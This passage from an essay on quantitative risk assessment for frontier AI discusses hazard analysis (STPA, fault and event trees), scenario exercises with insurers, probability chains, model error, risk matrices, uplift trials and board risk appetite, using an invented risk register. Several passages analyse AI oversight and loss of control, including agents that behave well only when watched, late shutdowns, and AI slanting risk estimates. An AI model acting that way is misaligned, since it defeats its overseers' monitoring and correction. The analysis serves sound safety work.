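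Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Repairing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot took little labor, but Google had a record of real incidents with which to compare the results. A company that uses STPA against entry B will have no such record, and if no attack happens, it won't know whether the analysis prevented one. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and recommends that developers try it on a single threat first.

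The six losses in Mylius's table all belong to the company: stolen intellectual property, lost productivity, a damaged reputation, financial loss, legal violations and lost operating capacity. Mylius notes that a full analysis could add losses to others, such as harm to national security. Carlucci and colleagues also drew the boundary of their analysis around the developer, and treated loss of life as a matter for society, a "higher-level stakeholder" outside it. They did so to keep the work manageable, which is reasonable in a demonstration. But STPA traces the causes of only the losses the analyst lists, so a company that lists only its own can use this safety engineering technique and produce an enterprise risk assessment.

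### How frontier developers choose their hazards

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier developers, and the researchers whose methods they use, select hazards for safety cases mainly by looking at what a model can do. They usually choose help with CBRN weapons and misalignment severe enough to cause a catastrophe. One influential definition sets the threshold for catastrophe at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

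Feakins and colleagues object that this can produce inconsistent lists. Goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal other than the one they intended, could lead to anything from flattery to disaster. They ask whether misspecification becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who should decide.

Their objection seems right. In Guide 51's terms, a threshold of this kind confuses a hazard with the severity of the harm it causes. A developer can still use severity to decide which hazards to study first, as long as it considers the worst harm each hazard could cause and not just the harm so far. A misspecified goal that produces flattery in a chatbot could be far more dangerous in an agent with access to a power grid, so it should stay on the list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and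 what the company has done about it.

They also criticise developers for considering hazards too late. Developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers do test engines against bird strikes, but their case for an aircraft's safety also depends on decisions they made throughout its design. A developer that starts listing hazards just before release has already made most of the comparable decisions, such as what data to train on.

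Mylius reports that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways to identify hazards but describe no systematic method. Both studies rely on published material, so companies may do more in private.

### Whether anyone can list the scenarios

An analyst can't draw a fault tree for an outcome that nobody has thought of, and Barrett and colleagues know of no technique, including STPA, that is guaranteed to find every hazard. This is a weakness of hazard analysis in general, though a developer could also use it to defend a short list of hazards. Practitioners often aim for less than a complete list. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines probabilistic modelling as an attempt to cover as many credible accident scenarios as possible. That is good enough for entry A, everyday bad advice, because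 complaints will soon reveal what the analysts missed, but for B or C the first sign of a missed scenario could be the catastrophe itself.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Drug regulators deal mostly with the observed kind. They know what liver damage looks like, so they mainly have to estimate how often a new drug causes it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts of frontier AI often lack both a description of the event and an estimate of its frequency.

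Analysts need descriptions of the possible disasters to add up their probabilities. If two disasters can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. But an analyst who can't tell the disasters apart will count some twice and omit others. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can list or describe the possible outcomes.

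An analyst can put all unimagined disasters into a category called "anything else" and give it a probability. This is mathematically valid, but the analyst would have no data or causal explanation to support the figure, and no way to estimate the size of the loss.

People also tend to fill the gap with past events and assume that the worst on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. A company that built its register only from past AI incidents would include many entries like A and leave out B.

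### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated exercise that would move catastrophes from the unimagined group to the imagined one:

1. A team of writers produces a detailed story of one catastrophe, ideally including the points at which someone could have prevented it.
2. Insurance underwriters, who work separately from the writers, estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it happened.
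3. The organisation in charge combines these figures with estimates for events that have really occurred, and publishes the story and the results.
4. The writers start on another story.

The exercise is based on the data call of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, in which the Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost them. One scenario involved a car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. No such attack had happened, but the description was specific enough for an insurer to identify its customers in the affected area.

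Carpenter and colleagues then compare their exercise with an analyst who never writes scenarios. In their model, a given type of catastrophe occurs at random, on average λ times a year, and causes an average loss of ξ, so its expected annual loss is λ × ξ. The analyst without scenarios notices an imagined catastrophe only with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is lower than the exercise's by (1 − π) × λ × ξ whenever π is less than 1.

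For entry B, λ × ξ is $1 billion a year. If π is 0.2, the analyst's estimate is $800 million lower than the exercise's. In the model, the analyst also underestimates how much losses vary, putting the standard deviation at about $45 billion instead of $100 billion. Carpenter and colleagues prove that these shortfalls accumulate across many types of catastrophe, and that the exercise is most valuable in its early rounds and when people who don't use it are slow to notice new dangers.

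These results measure the analyst's error against the exercise's estimate, not the true expected loss, so they are less impressive than they may seem. Carpenter and colleagues allow underwriters to misjudge the size of a loss, but in their main results they assume that these errors average zero. Suppose instead that the true rate for B is 1 in 100,000, so that the true expected loss is $100 million, and the underwriters put the rate at 1 in 10,000. The exercise would give an estimate of $1 billion, while the analyst who noticed only a fifth of the risk would estimate $200 million, which is much closer to the true figure.

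Carpenter and colleagues propose to guard against exaggerated fears by keeping the underwriters independent, so that they can give a frightening story a very low probability. This works if underwriters are good at recognising implausible stories, but the model simply assumes they are. The terrorism data call provides little evidence of this skill, since it mainly collects insurers' estimates of what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. It is therefore a much stronger precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities.

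In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (August 2026) called on the US government to set up a version of its terrorism insurance data call for AI catastrophes. For the existing data call, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes one terrorism scenario a year, and all but the smallest relevant insurers must respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists destroy several data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, disable a large cloud provider with a cyberattack. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

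The proposal accepts that AI catastrophes could be much larger than anything in the data calls, and that one could set off others. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, was estimated to cause more than $240 billion in losses. The loss in entry B is about 40 times as large. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that a biological weapon or a cyberattack would cause the kinds of damage that insurers already estimate, whether or not AI was involved. That is a good answer for misuse, but it doesn't help much with a permanent loss of control, which has no close equivalent among the events insurers have records of.

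Another difficulty is that insurers estimate what their policies would pay, and many of the million people killed in entry B would have no policy that covered their deaths. A government that used the insurers' total as its measure of harm would leave out most of the victims unless it added its own estimate of uninsured deaths. At a few million dollars a year, the exercise still seems well worth trying, mainly for its scenarios and loss estimates, since its probabilities would deserve much less trust.

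### Starting from losses instead of failures

STPA is another way to deal with scenarios that nobody has imagined. The analyst begins with losses, and can list "a million people die" without knowing what would cause the deaths. Mylius points out that STPA doesn't presuppose how a system will fail, and that the four questions about each control action break the search into smaller pieces. A company with 25 control actions has 100 questions to answer, however many faults its systems could develop.

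But the questions cover only the controllers in the diagram. If an analyst leaves out the contractor who maintains the monitoring system, for example, the analysis won't cover what happens if the contractor switches it off. Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues both studied AI agents that work inside an AI company, but their diagrams were quite different. Mylius included more than a dozen entities, among them monitors, auditors and a team that designs mock attacks. Carlucci and colleagues included three controllers: a safety and security team, the company's software engineers and the agent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources.

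The search for causes in the fourth step has no natural end either. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) developed a more formal way to write causal scenarios, partly so that analysts could review their completeness. A standard format makes gaps easier to see, but someone still has to imagine why a committee would approve a dangerous model. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model suggest scenarios and a separate instance group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider, so they treat the results as candidates and not a complete list.

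STPA reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Analysts can probably write a nearly complete list of catastrophic losses, because there are only so many kinds of catastrophic outcome. They can also check every control action in their diagram, but they can't show that the diagram includes everyone who matters or that they have thought of every reason for a bad decision. Scenario writers could help find those reasons by taking an unsafe control action, such as a late shutdown, and inventing several different stories that end in it.

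### Misuse, loss of control and slow harm

Hazard analysis suits mass-casualty misuse well because an attack has a recognisable outcome and stages that must succeed in order, so analysts can lay it out as a tree. For cyberattacks, Carlucci and colleagues note that analysts can use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, along with decades of evidence about real attacks. Biological attacks are rarer, but their general stages are clear enough to show where a safeguard would help.

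Attackers adapt, however. In the fault tree for entry B, better safeguards on the public model could lead an attacker to look for a stolen copy instead. A company that strengthened the safeguards on one branch and assumed the danger from the other was unchanged would overestimate its progress. It should redraw the tree whenever it changes a major safeguard.

STPA fits loss of control only partly, but it is good at finding weaknesses in the human side of control. For example, Carlucci and colleagues examined a case in which the order to stop an agent comes only after it has produced something harmful. The safety team might have noticed the danger but needed several people's permission to act, or the warning might have been waiting in a queue. In the public documents they studied, companies described reviewing agents' work after a session had finished, by which time an engineer could already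 have merged the agent's code. Companies can fix these problems, and they don't need a theory of misalignment to find them.

Scenarios are harder to analyse when the AI system responds to its own safeguards. The event tree for entry C branches on whether monitoring, staff and the shutdown each work, and a simple version treats them as independent barriers, which is reasonable for an ordinary malfunction. But if an agent behaves well only when it is likely to be caught, good results under strong monitoring are little evidence of what it does under weak monitoring, and several barriers could fail for the same reason. Carpenter and colleagues raise a related concern about *Dark Speculation*'s own exercise, that a misaligned system might prefer harmful actions that people have not yet imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for companies and governments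 to learn from one another.

Barrett and colleagues see some grounds for optimism about applying STPA to AI. Safety engineers have long used it on systems that include people, who can also deceive their supervisors, and a chief executive can control an organisation that is collectively far more capable than any one person. But they caution that AI systems may differ from people in speed and in the scale at which they can deceive, and they leave open whether STPA would work for much more advanced AI. They suggest that even if no effective control structure is possible, the analysis could still show designers that they shouldn't build the system.

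Slow societal harm fits these methods worst because it often has no trigger from which to start an event tree and no single moment to serve as the top event of a fault tree. However, Carlucci and colleagues found that the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) can handle gradual change inside a company. Analysts using FRAM examine how small, normal variations in everyday work can combine. Carlucci and colleagues describe a developer whose staff grant more and more exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything and review a growing volume of code with the same number of people. Each decision is sensible, but together they gradually weaken the company's safeguards.

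Across a whole society, it may be unclear who the controller is. If doctors lose the ability to spot tumours unaided, the controller could be the hospitals that employ them, the developers that sell the hospitals software, or the regulators that oversee the developers. An STPA analyst could treat a health ministry as the controller and ask what feedback it receives about doctors' unaided skills. Finding that it receives none would be useful. But no ministry is in charge of how much influence people have over their economy as AI replaces their work, and Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not yet cover systems without a single controller. The exercise with writers and underwriters does not cover this kind of gradual change either, because Carpenter and colleagues deliberately exclude slowly changing risks from their model and count only sudden losses.

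## Estimating the probability and size of events that have never happened

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Hazard analysis helps a company identify scenarios, but to decide how seriously to take them, the company also needs to estimate their likelihood and consequences. Those estimates are much harder to make when the event has no precedent.

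A set of triplets contains more information than an expected loss. Entry B in the example register, the AI-assisted attack, has one probability (1 in 10,000 per year) and one loss ($10 trillion). A fuller entry would list attacks of several sizes, each with its own probability, so a reader could find the chance of more than 10,000 deaths or more than 10 million. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) describes quantitative results as a probability distribution of outcomes and contrasts them with qualitative assessments, which generally produce adjectives such as "small".

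### What a clean record can show

Organisations using the AI RMF first estimate likelihood in a subcategory called Map 5.1. NIST asks them to base the estimate on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders "or other data". These sources work well for entry A, everyday bad advice, because the company has a million cases a year to count. They are of little use for B, because the attacker is not an expected user and no past use of AI has killed a million people, so there is no such incident to report. The estimate for B therefore depends almost entirely on "other data", which NIST does not specify.

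Under another subcategory, Measure 1.1, NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. That is better than leaving them out, but a company could write "no incidents on record" beside B for one subcategory and "not measurable" for the other without learning anything about the risk.

A record without incidents is still evidence of how likely an incident is. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on p, and the true probability could be anywhere below it, including very close to it.

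Suppose ten developers have each run a frontier model for three years without an attack like B. That makes 30 system-years, so the upper bound is about 1 in 10 per year. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 system-years without an attack. Those years would also have to be comparable, and a year with a 2023 model reveals little about a far more capable model. The lack of biological attacks in recent years does set an upper bound on that risk, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but the bound is loose and mostly reflects the period before the newest models existed.

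Aviation has the same difficulty. According to Murray and colleagues, US rules require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years. To demonstrate this through test flights alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers can instead test parts separately and combine their failure rates.

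*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI developers can't easily do the same. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can divide a power grid into generators and transformers. Fine-tuning also changes how a model behaves, and the model may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate.

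### Multiplying the links of a chain

Analysts who can't count an event can estimate the steps that lead to it and multiply them. For B, the company might use these invented figures:

1. There is a 10% chance in a given year that someone with the intent and practical skill to kill on this scale tries to get help from the company's model.
2. There is a 5% chance that the safeguards then fail and the model gives useful help.
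3. There is a 2% chance that the company's monitoring team and the authorities then fail to stop the attack.

The product is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 per year, which is the figure in the register.

The last two figures have to be conditional on the steps before them. The 2% should be the chance of missing an attacker who has already got past the safeguards, and such a person is probably better than most at hiding their intentions. If whatever fools the safeguards always fools the monitoring team and the authorities too, the 2% becomes 100%. The overall probability is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 1, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times higher. B's expected loss rises from $1 billion to $50 billion a year, as much as the company owns, even though the estimates for the attackers and the safeguards haven't changed.

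*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume the quantities in them are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling these relationships is laborious, because a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs. Each relationship also needs its own estimate, which can add more uncertainty than it removes.

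Long chains are especially easy to misuse. If ten steps each have a 50% chance, multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 in 1,000, but if all ten depend on the same cause, the true figure could be 1 in 2. A reviewer who sees a very small probability at the end of a long chain should first ask what could make several steps succeed together.

### Allowing for mistakes in the analysis

The people who build the chain can also make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To find the overall probability, a reader has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, then:

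P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a consultant estimates the probability of entry C, loss of control, at 1 in a million per year, the low end of the range in the register. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the probability of C is 1 in 1,000 per year. The probability that the analysis is sound and C occurs is about 1 in a million. The probability that the analysis is flawed and C occurs is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the consultant's estimate. This raises C's expected loss from $10 million to $110 million a year, about nine-tenths of which comes from the possibility of a flaw.

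The same correction, using the reviewer's two assumptions, raises the probability for B only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.09 in 10,000. Model error matters most when someone claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This estimate also excludes flaws that nobody notices.

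Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test suffered from a model error. Its designers understood the physics and knew the stakes, but they neglected the reactions of one form of lithium and got an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

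Another example is a safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A key analysis behind the report put the chance that the collider would create a form of matter that destroyed the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk being estimated.

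After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people could only exist on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion, so correcting a flaw does not always raise the estimate. The same problem affects estimates of the worst form of C, human extinction. Nobody would be left to record it, so its absence from history is weaker evidence of safety than the 3/n rule suggests.

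One objection to Ord and colleagues is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true probability is lower. They accept this for ordinary probabilities, but reply that an estimate close to zero has much more room to rise than to fall. A more serious problem, which they admit, is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. If the reviewer had chosen 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total for C would have been about 1 in 10,000. The formula is therefore better for challenging an overconfident estimate than for producing a new one.

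A second, independent analysis can reduce the problem. If two independent analyses each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But two teams that rely on the same model evaluations and assumptions about attackers are not independent, so a second analysis may help much less.

### Heavy tails and misleading averages

Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total. The average loss then depends on events that may not appear in any record. The table below divides AI-assisted attacks by size. The figures are invented, except for the row for 1 million deaths, which matches B. The attacks in each row kill ten times as many people as those in the row above and are one-fifth as likely.

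| Deaths in one attack | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 400 | 25 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 75 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 175 |
| 10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 375 |
| 100 million | 1 in 250,000 | 400 | 775 |

An analyst who stops at attacks that kill 1 million people gets an average of 175 deaths a year, while one who includes the last two rows gets 775, even though they agree about every attack they both considered. The average grows as larger attacks are added, so it depends on how large the analyst assumes an attack can be, and that assumption has the least evidence of anything in the table. Most decades would have no attacks of these sizes, so an average taken from experience would usually be zero.

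It therefore helps to report both the average loss and the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. In the table, the chance of an attack that kills at least 1 million people is about 1.24 in 10,000 per year, and adding rows for even larger attacks would barely change it.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories on one side and severity categories on the other. An assessor puts each risk in a square, and the square determines its rating. Matrices are quick to use and easy to explain to a board, but they can rank risks in the wrong order.

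*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from a well-known critique by Cox. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. On a US military scale, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the first would be rated negligible in severity and medium overall, while the second would be rated high overall. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

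Cox showed in 2008 that matrices can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Suppose that in the example company's matrix, "rare" means less than 1% a year and "catastrophic" means more than $1 trillion. B belongs in the square for rare and catastrophic risks, and so does C at any probability from 1 in a million to just under 1 in 100 a year. Expected losses in that square run from $10 million to almost $100 billion a year, and the matrix gives managers no reason to treat them differently.

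Cox's most worrying result is that a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common events are mild and severe ones are rare. A list of AI risks that runs from everyday bad advice to mass-casualty attacks has roughly this pattern. A company can still use a matrix to present its results, but it should calculate them first.

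### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI from nuclear engineering, where it is used to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. They ask assessors for probability bands that span orders of magnitude, because there are no historical data for calculating precise probabilities. Murray and colleagues summarise the method's formula as the probability that a dangerous capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability of harm if someone does.

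The assessors then combine likelihood with severity on a ten-level scale. This is also a matrix, but its likelihood levels correspond to defined odds, so it should not group a 1 in a million risk with a 1 in 100 risk. The assessors record their assumptions and uncertainties at each step.

Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a first assessment, but the bands can become very wide. If the range for each of three links spans a factor of ten, the range for their product spans a factor of 1,000, which would cover most of the disputed range for C.

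Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI use a more detailed method. They object that developers' safety frameworks set limits on a model's capabilities, which are only a source of risk, and don't estimate the harm that could follow. Their method divides each misuse scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Analysts first estimate these for attackers who have no help from AI. Experts then judge how the estimates would change if attackers had AI systems that could complete increasingly hard test tasks. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of annual losses.

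*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, so they covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model answer as five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

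In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated losses. The results depend heavily on whether human experts or a language model made the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were more than ten times the model's in some cases. Eight of the nine results use only the model's estimates, so they could be much too low.

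The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also acknowledge a problem with heavy tails, because they asked experts for their uncertainty about average damage, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they estimate an average. In the human experts' results for ransomware, the average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses. The researchers suggest modelling the extremes separately.

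Another limitation, which matters even more for B, is that the method estimates how much AI increases an existing risk. If nobody has ever attempted a kind of attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. Someone has to choose an absolute number of attackers instead, which the researchers describe as a different kind of problem. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, and they do not model how defenders might respond. Both choices could make the estimates too high for a well-guarded model.

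Another approach is to ask experts about the catastrophe directly, as Saeri and colleagues did in their survey. Participants needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. Such people know the subject but may not be good at judging the probability of rare events. Breaking an estimate into steps at least lets reviewers identify which steps they disagree with.

### One link measured in a laboratory

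For some links, researchers can run an experiment instead of guessing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier language models. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on tasks that simulate part of the process of making a virus. The language models had no safety classifiers, which normally screen for dangerous biology.

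Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62, is compatible with a small hindrance, no effect or a substantial benefit.

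Suppose the 10% in the first step of the chain for B came from a judgement about attackers who had only the internet. Multiplying it by 1.4 raises B from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4 in 10,000. The interval would put B between 0.74 and 2.62 in 10,000, so the upper end is about three and a half times the lower. The large, careful trial has narrowed this step, but in this example the result depends more on whether monitoring fails whenever the safeguards fail, which is still unknown and changes B by a factor of fifty.

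The calculation also goes beyond what the trial can support. Hong and colleagues did not ask participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process. Few participants completed the core tasks, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A company should not apply the result to newer models or to trained biologists.

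The trial is still much better evidence than a written test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems solved on a computer from about 5% to over 17%. An analyst who used that result for the practical link would have more than tripled its estimated probability. Physical skill may account for much of the difference between the two studies. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

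The trial was also a rare test of expert forecasts. In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Their forecasts were about five times the actual rate for the AI group and nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group. This is a good reason to give wide ranges for links that nobody has tested, though one trial can't show that experts always exaggerate AI's effects.

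### Whether a weak number is better than none

The case for rough estimates is that a company has to decide whether to release a model, and if it releases one without estimating the risk, it still acts as though the risk were small enough. *Big bang, low bar* makes this argument with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like AI companies, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The article argues that there is no alternative to imprecise expert judgement when doing nothing is one of the options.

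Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates are easier to correct than verbal ones. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cyber losses could fit almost any later figure, but a prediction of a tenfold increase is clearly wrong if losses barely change. Two people who disagree about B can also compare their chains and find, for example, that they differ only about the monitoring.

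However, a poorly supported estimate can give people more confidence than the evidence justifies. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warned that detailed models may produce "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. A developer that wants to release a model could also choose 2% instead of 20% for the last link in B, and no record of past attacks would contradict it. Executives who see the result in a spreadsheet may not ask how it was estimated.

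Nobody can check a finished model of a catastrophe against results either. An insurer can compare its flood estimates with actual floods, but catastrophe estimates are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. The workshop paper suggests testing parts of a model with experiments and varying the inputs to see which ones change the conclusion. These checks could show that the final probability is unreliable, but they could not prove that it is right.

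Workshop participants did not agree on how much detail a model needs or how often its owners should update it. Some doubted that language models should replace human experts, and the paper notes that using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is somewhat circular, especially if a more capable system might slant its answers. Participants were more supportive of using several imperfect models together, as weather forecasters do. Differences between the models' estimates show which assumptions matter.

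According to the paper, many current risk models give lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that an AI model is safe to release. How low the probability must be before release is a separate question about how much risk society should accept.

In the chain for B, the 10% figure for attackers is little more than a guess. But whether it is 1% or 50%, making the monitoring independent of the safeguards would cut the risk by up to fifty times, so the company can act on that comparison without knowing the absolute probability. It should not tell a regulator only that the risk is 1 in 10,000. A more honest entry in the register would give the risk as 1 in 10,000 if the monitoring is independent and 1 in 200 if it always fails along with the safeguards, and would note that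 the other two links are untested. A reviewer could then ask for evidence about the monitoring first.

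## Setting a company's risk appetite when losses exceed its assets

Once a company has estimated its risks, its board has to decide how much risk to accept. The enterprise framing works reasonably well for losses the company could survive, but badly for an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people (entry B in the example register), because almost all of that loss falls on people outside the company.

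### How a board sets appetite and tolerance

Risk appetite is how much risk an organisation chooses to take in general, and risk tolerance is how much it will accept on a particular matter. For example, a board with a large appetite for commercial risk might approve a costly model that may never make a profit, but tolerate no more than an hour of downtime a month.

COSO, a committee sponsored by five US accounting and finance associations, published the well-known guide *Enterprise Risk Management* in 2017. COSO treats appetite as part of strategy. Executives decide what types and amount of risk to accept in pursuit of value, and the board oversees that choice. COSO defines tolerance as the acceptable range of results around a target. The example company might expect 1 million cases a year of entry A, everyday bad advice, and require an explanation for any year with more than 1.1 million.

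A tolerance of this kind is nearly useless for B, because the results will look acceptable until the disaster whether its annual probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 200. The board would have to base its tolerance on the estimated probability itself or on something it can check beforehand, such as how often dangerous requests get past the safeguards in tests.

Under ISO 31000, an organisation specifies how much risk it may take in relation to its objectives and uses that limit to set criteria for judging each risk. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and the board or a similar body for overseeing that work.

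NIST's IR 8286 series on cybersecurity describes in more detail how a risk reaches the board. Leaders state a risk appetite, and managers turn it into specific tolerances, such as a deadline for repairing severe software flaws. Staff keep a risk register for each system, managers combine these into registers for each part of the organisation, and senior staff merge those into one enterprise register. Leaders see a short profile of the risks that matter most to the enterprise.

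In the example company, the people who test models for biological capabilities would probably make the first entry for B. That entry could disappear at any of the later mergers. If staff send the board only risks with an expected cost to the company above $100 million a year, the directors may never discuss B, depending on what cost the staff assign to a million deaths.

### Risk tolerance in the AI RMF

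NIST's AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry guideline sets one, NIST asks organisations to define a reasonable tolerance and then use the framework to manage risks. It accepts that in some settings people have not yet worked out how to specify a tolerance, and that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable there.

At least three subcategories of the framework nevertheless depend on a tolerance:

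- Under Govern 1.3, organisations use their tolerance to decide how much risk management they need.
- Under Map 1.5, they determine their tolerances and document them.
- Under Measure 2.6, they show that a system is safe to deploy and that its remaining risk does not exceed their tolerance.

Suppose two companies both estimate the probability of B at 1 in 10,000 per year. One tolerates a probability of up to 1 in 1,000, and the other up to 1 in a million. Both have followed the framework, but only the first can release its model. Under Govern 1.3, the first company could also justify doing less risk management.

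NIST had good reason not to specify a risk tolerance in the AI RMF, which is voluntary and covers everything from spam filters to frontier models. No single tolerance would suit all its users. But B's victims have no say in the company's tolerance. Legislators can set a threshold on the victims' behalf. If legislators haven't, directors may base the tolerance on what the company itself could lose.

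### The most a company can lose

The example company has $50 billion in assets, and its shareholders do not normally have to pay its debts with their own money. If B happens, the company can lose $50 billion and no more, although the attack causes a loss of $10 trillion. Its expected loss is:

$50 billion × 1/10,000 = $5 million a year

Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, 200 times the company's. More generally, for an event with annual probability p and loss L, the expected annual loss is p × L for society but only p × min(L, W) for a company with assets W.

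| Entry | Society's expected loss per year | Company's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| A: everyday bad advice | $1 billion | $1 billion, if it compensates everyone |
| B: AI-assisted attack | $1 billion | $5 million |
| C: loss of control | $10 million to $100 billion | $50,000 to $500 million |

The cap makes no difference to A, because the losses arrive in small amounts that the company can afford. (Few people would sue over $1,000 of bad advice, so the real cost to the company could be much lower.) A costs the company 200 times as much as B. C can no longer rank first, because even at a probability of 1 in 100 per year it costs the company only half as much as A.

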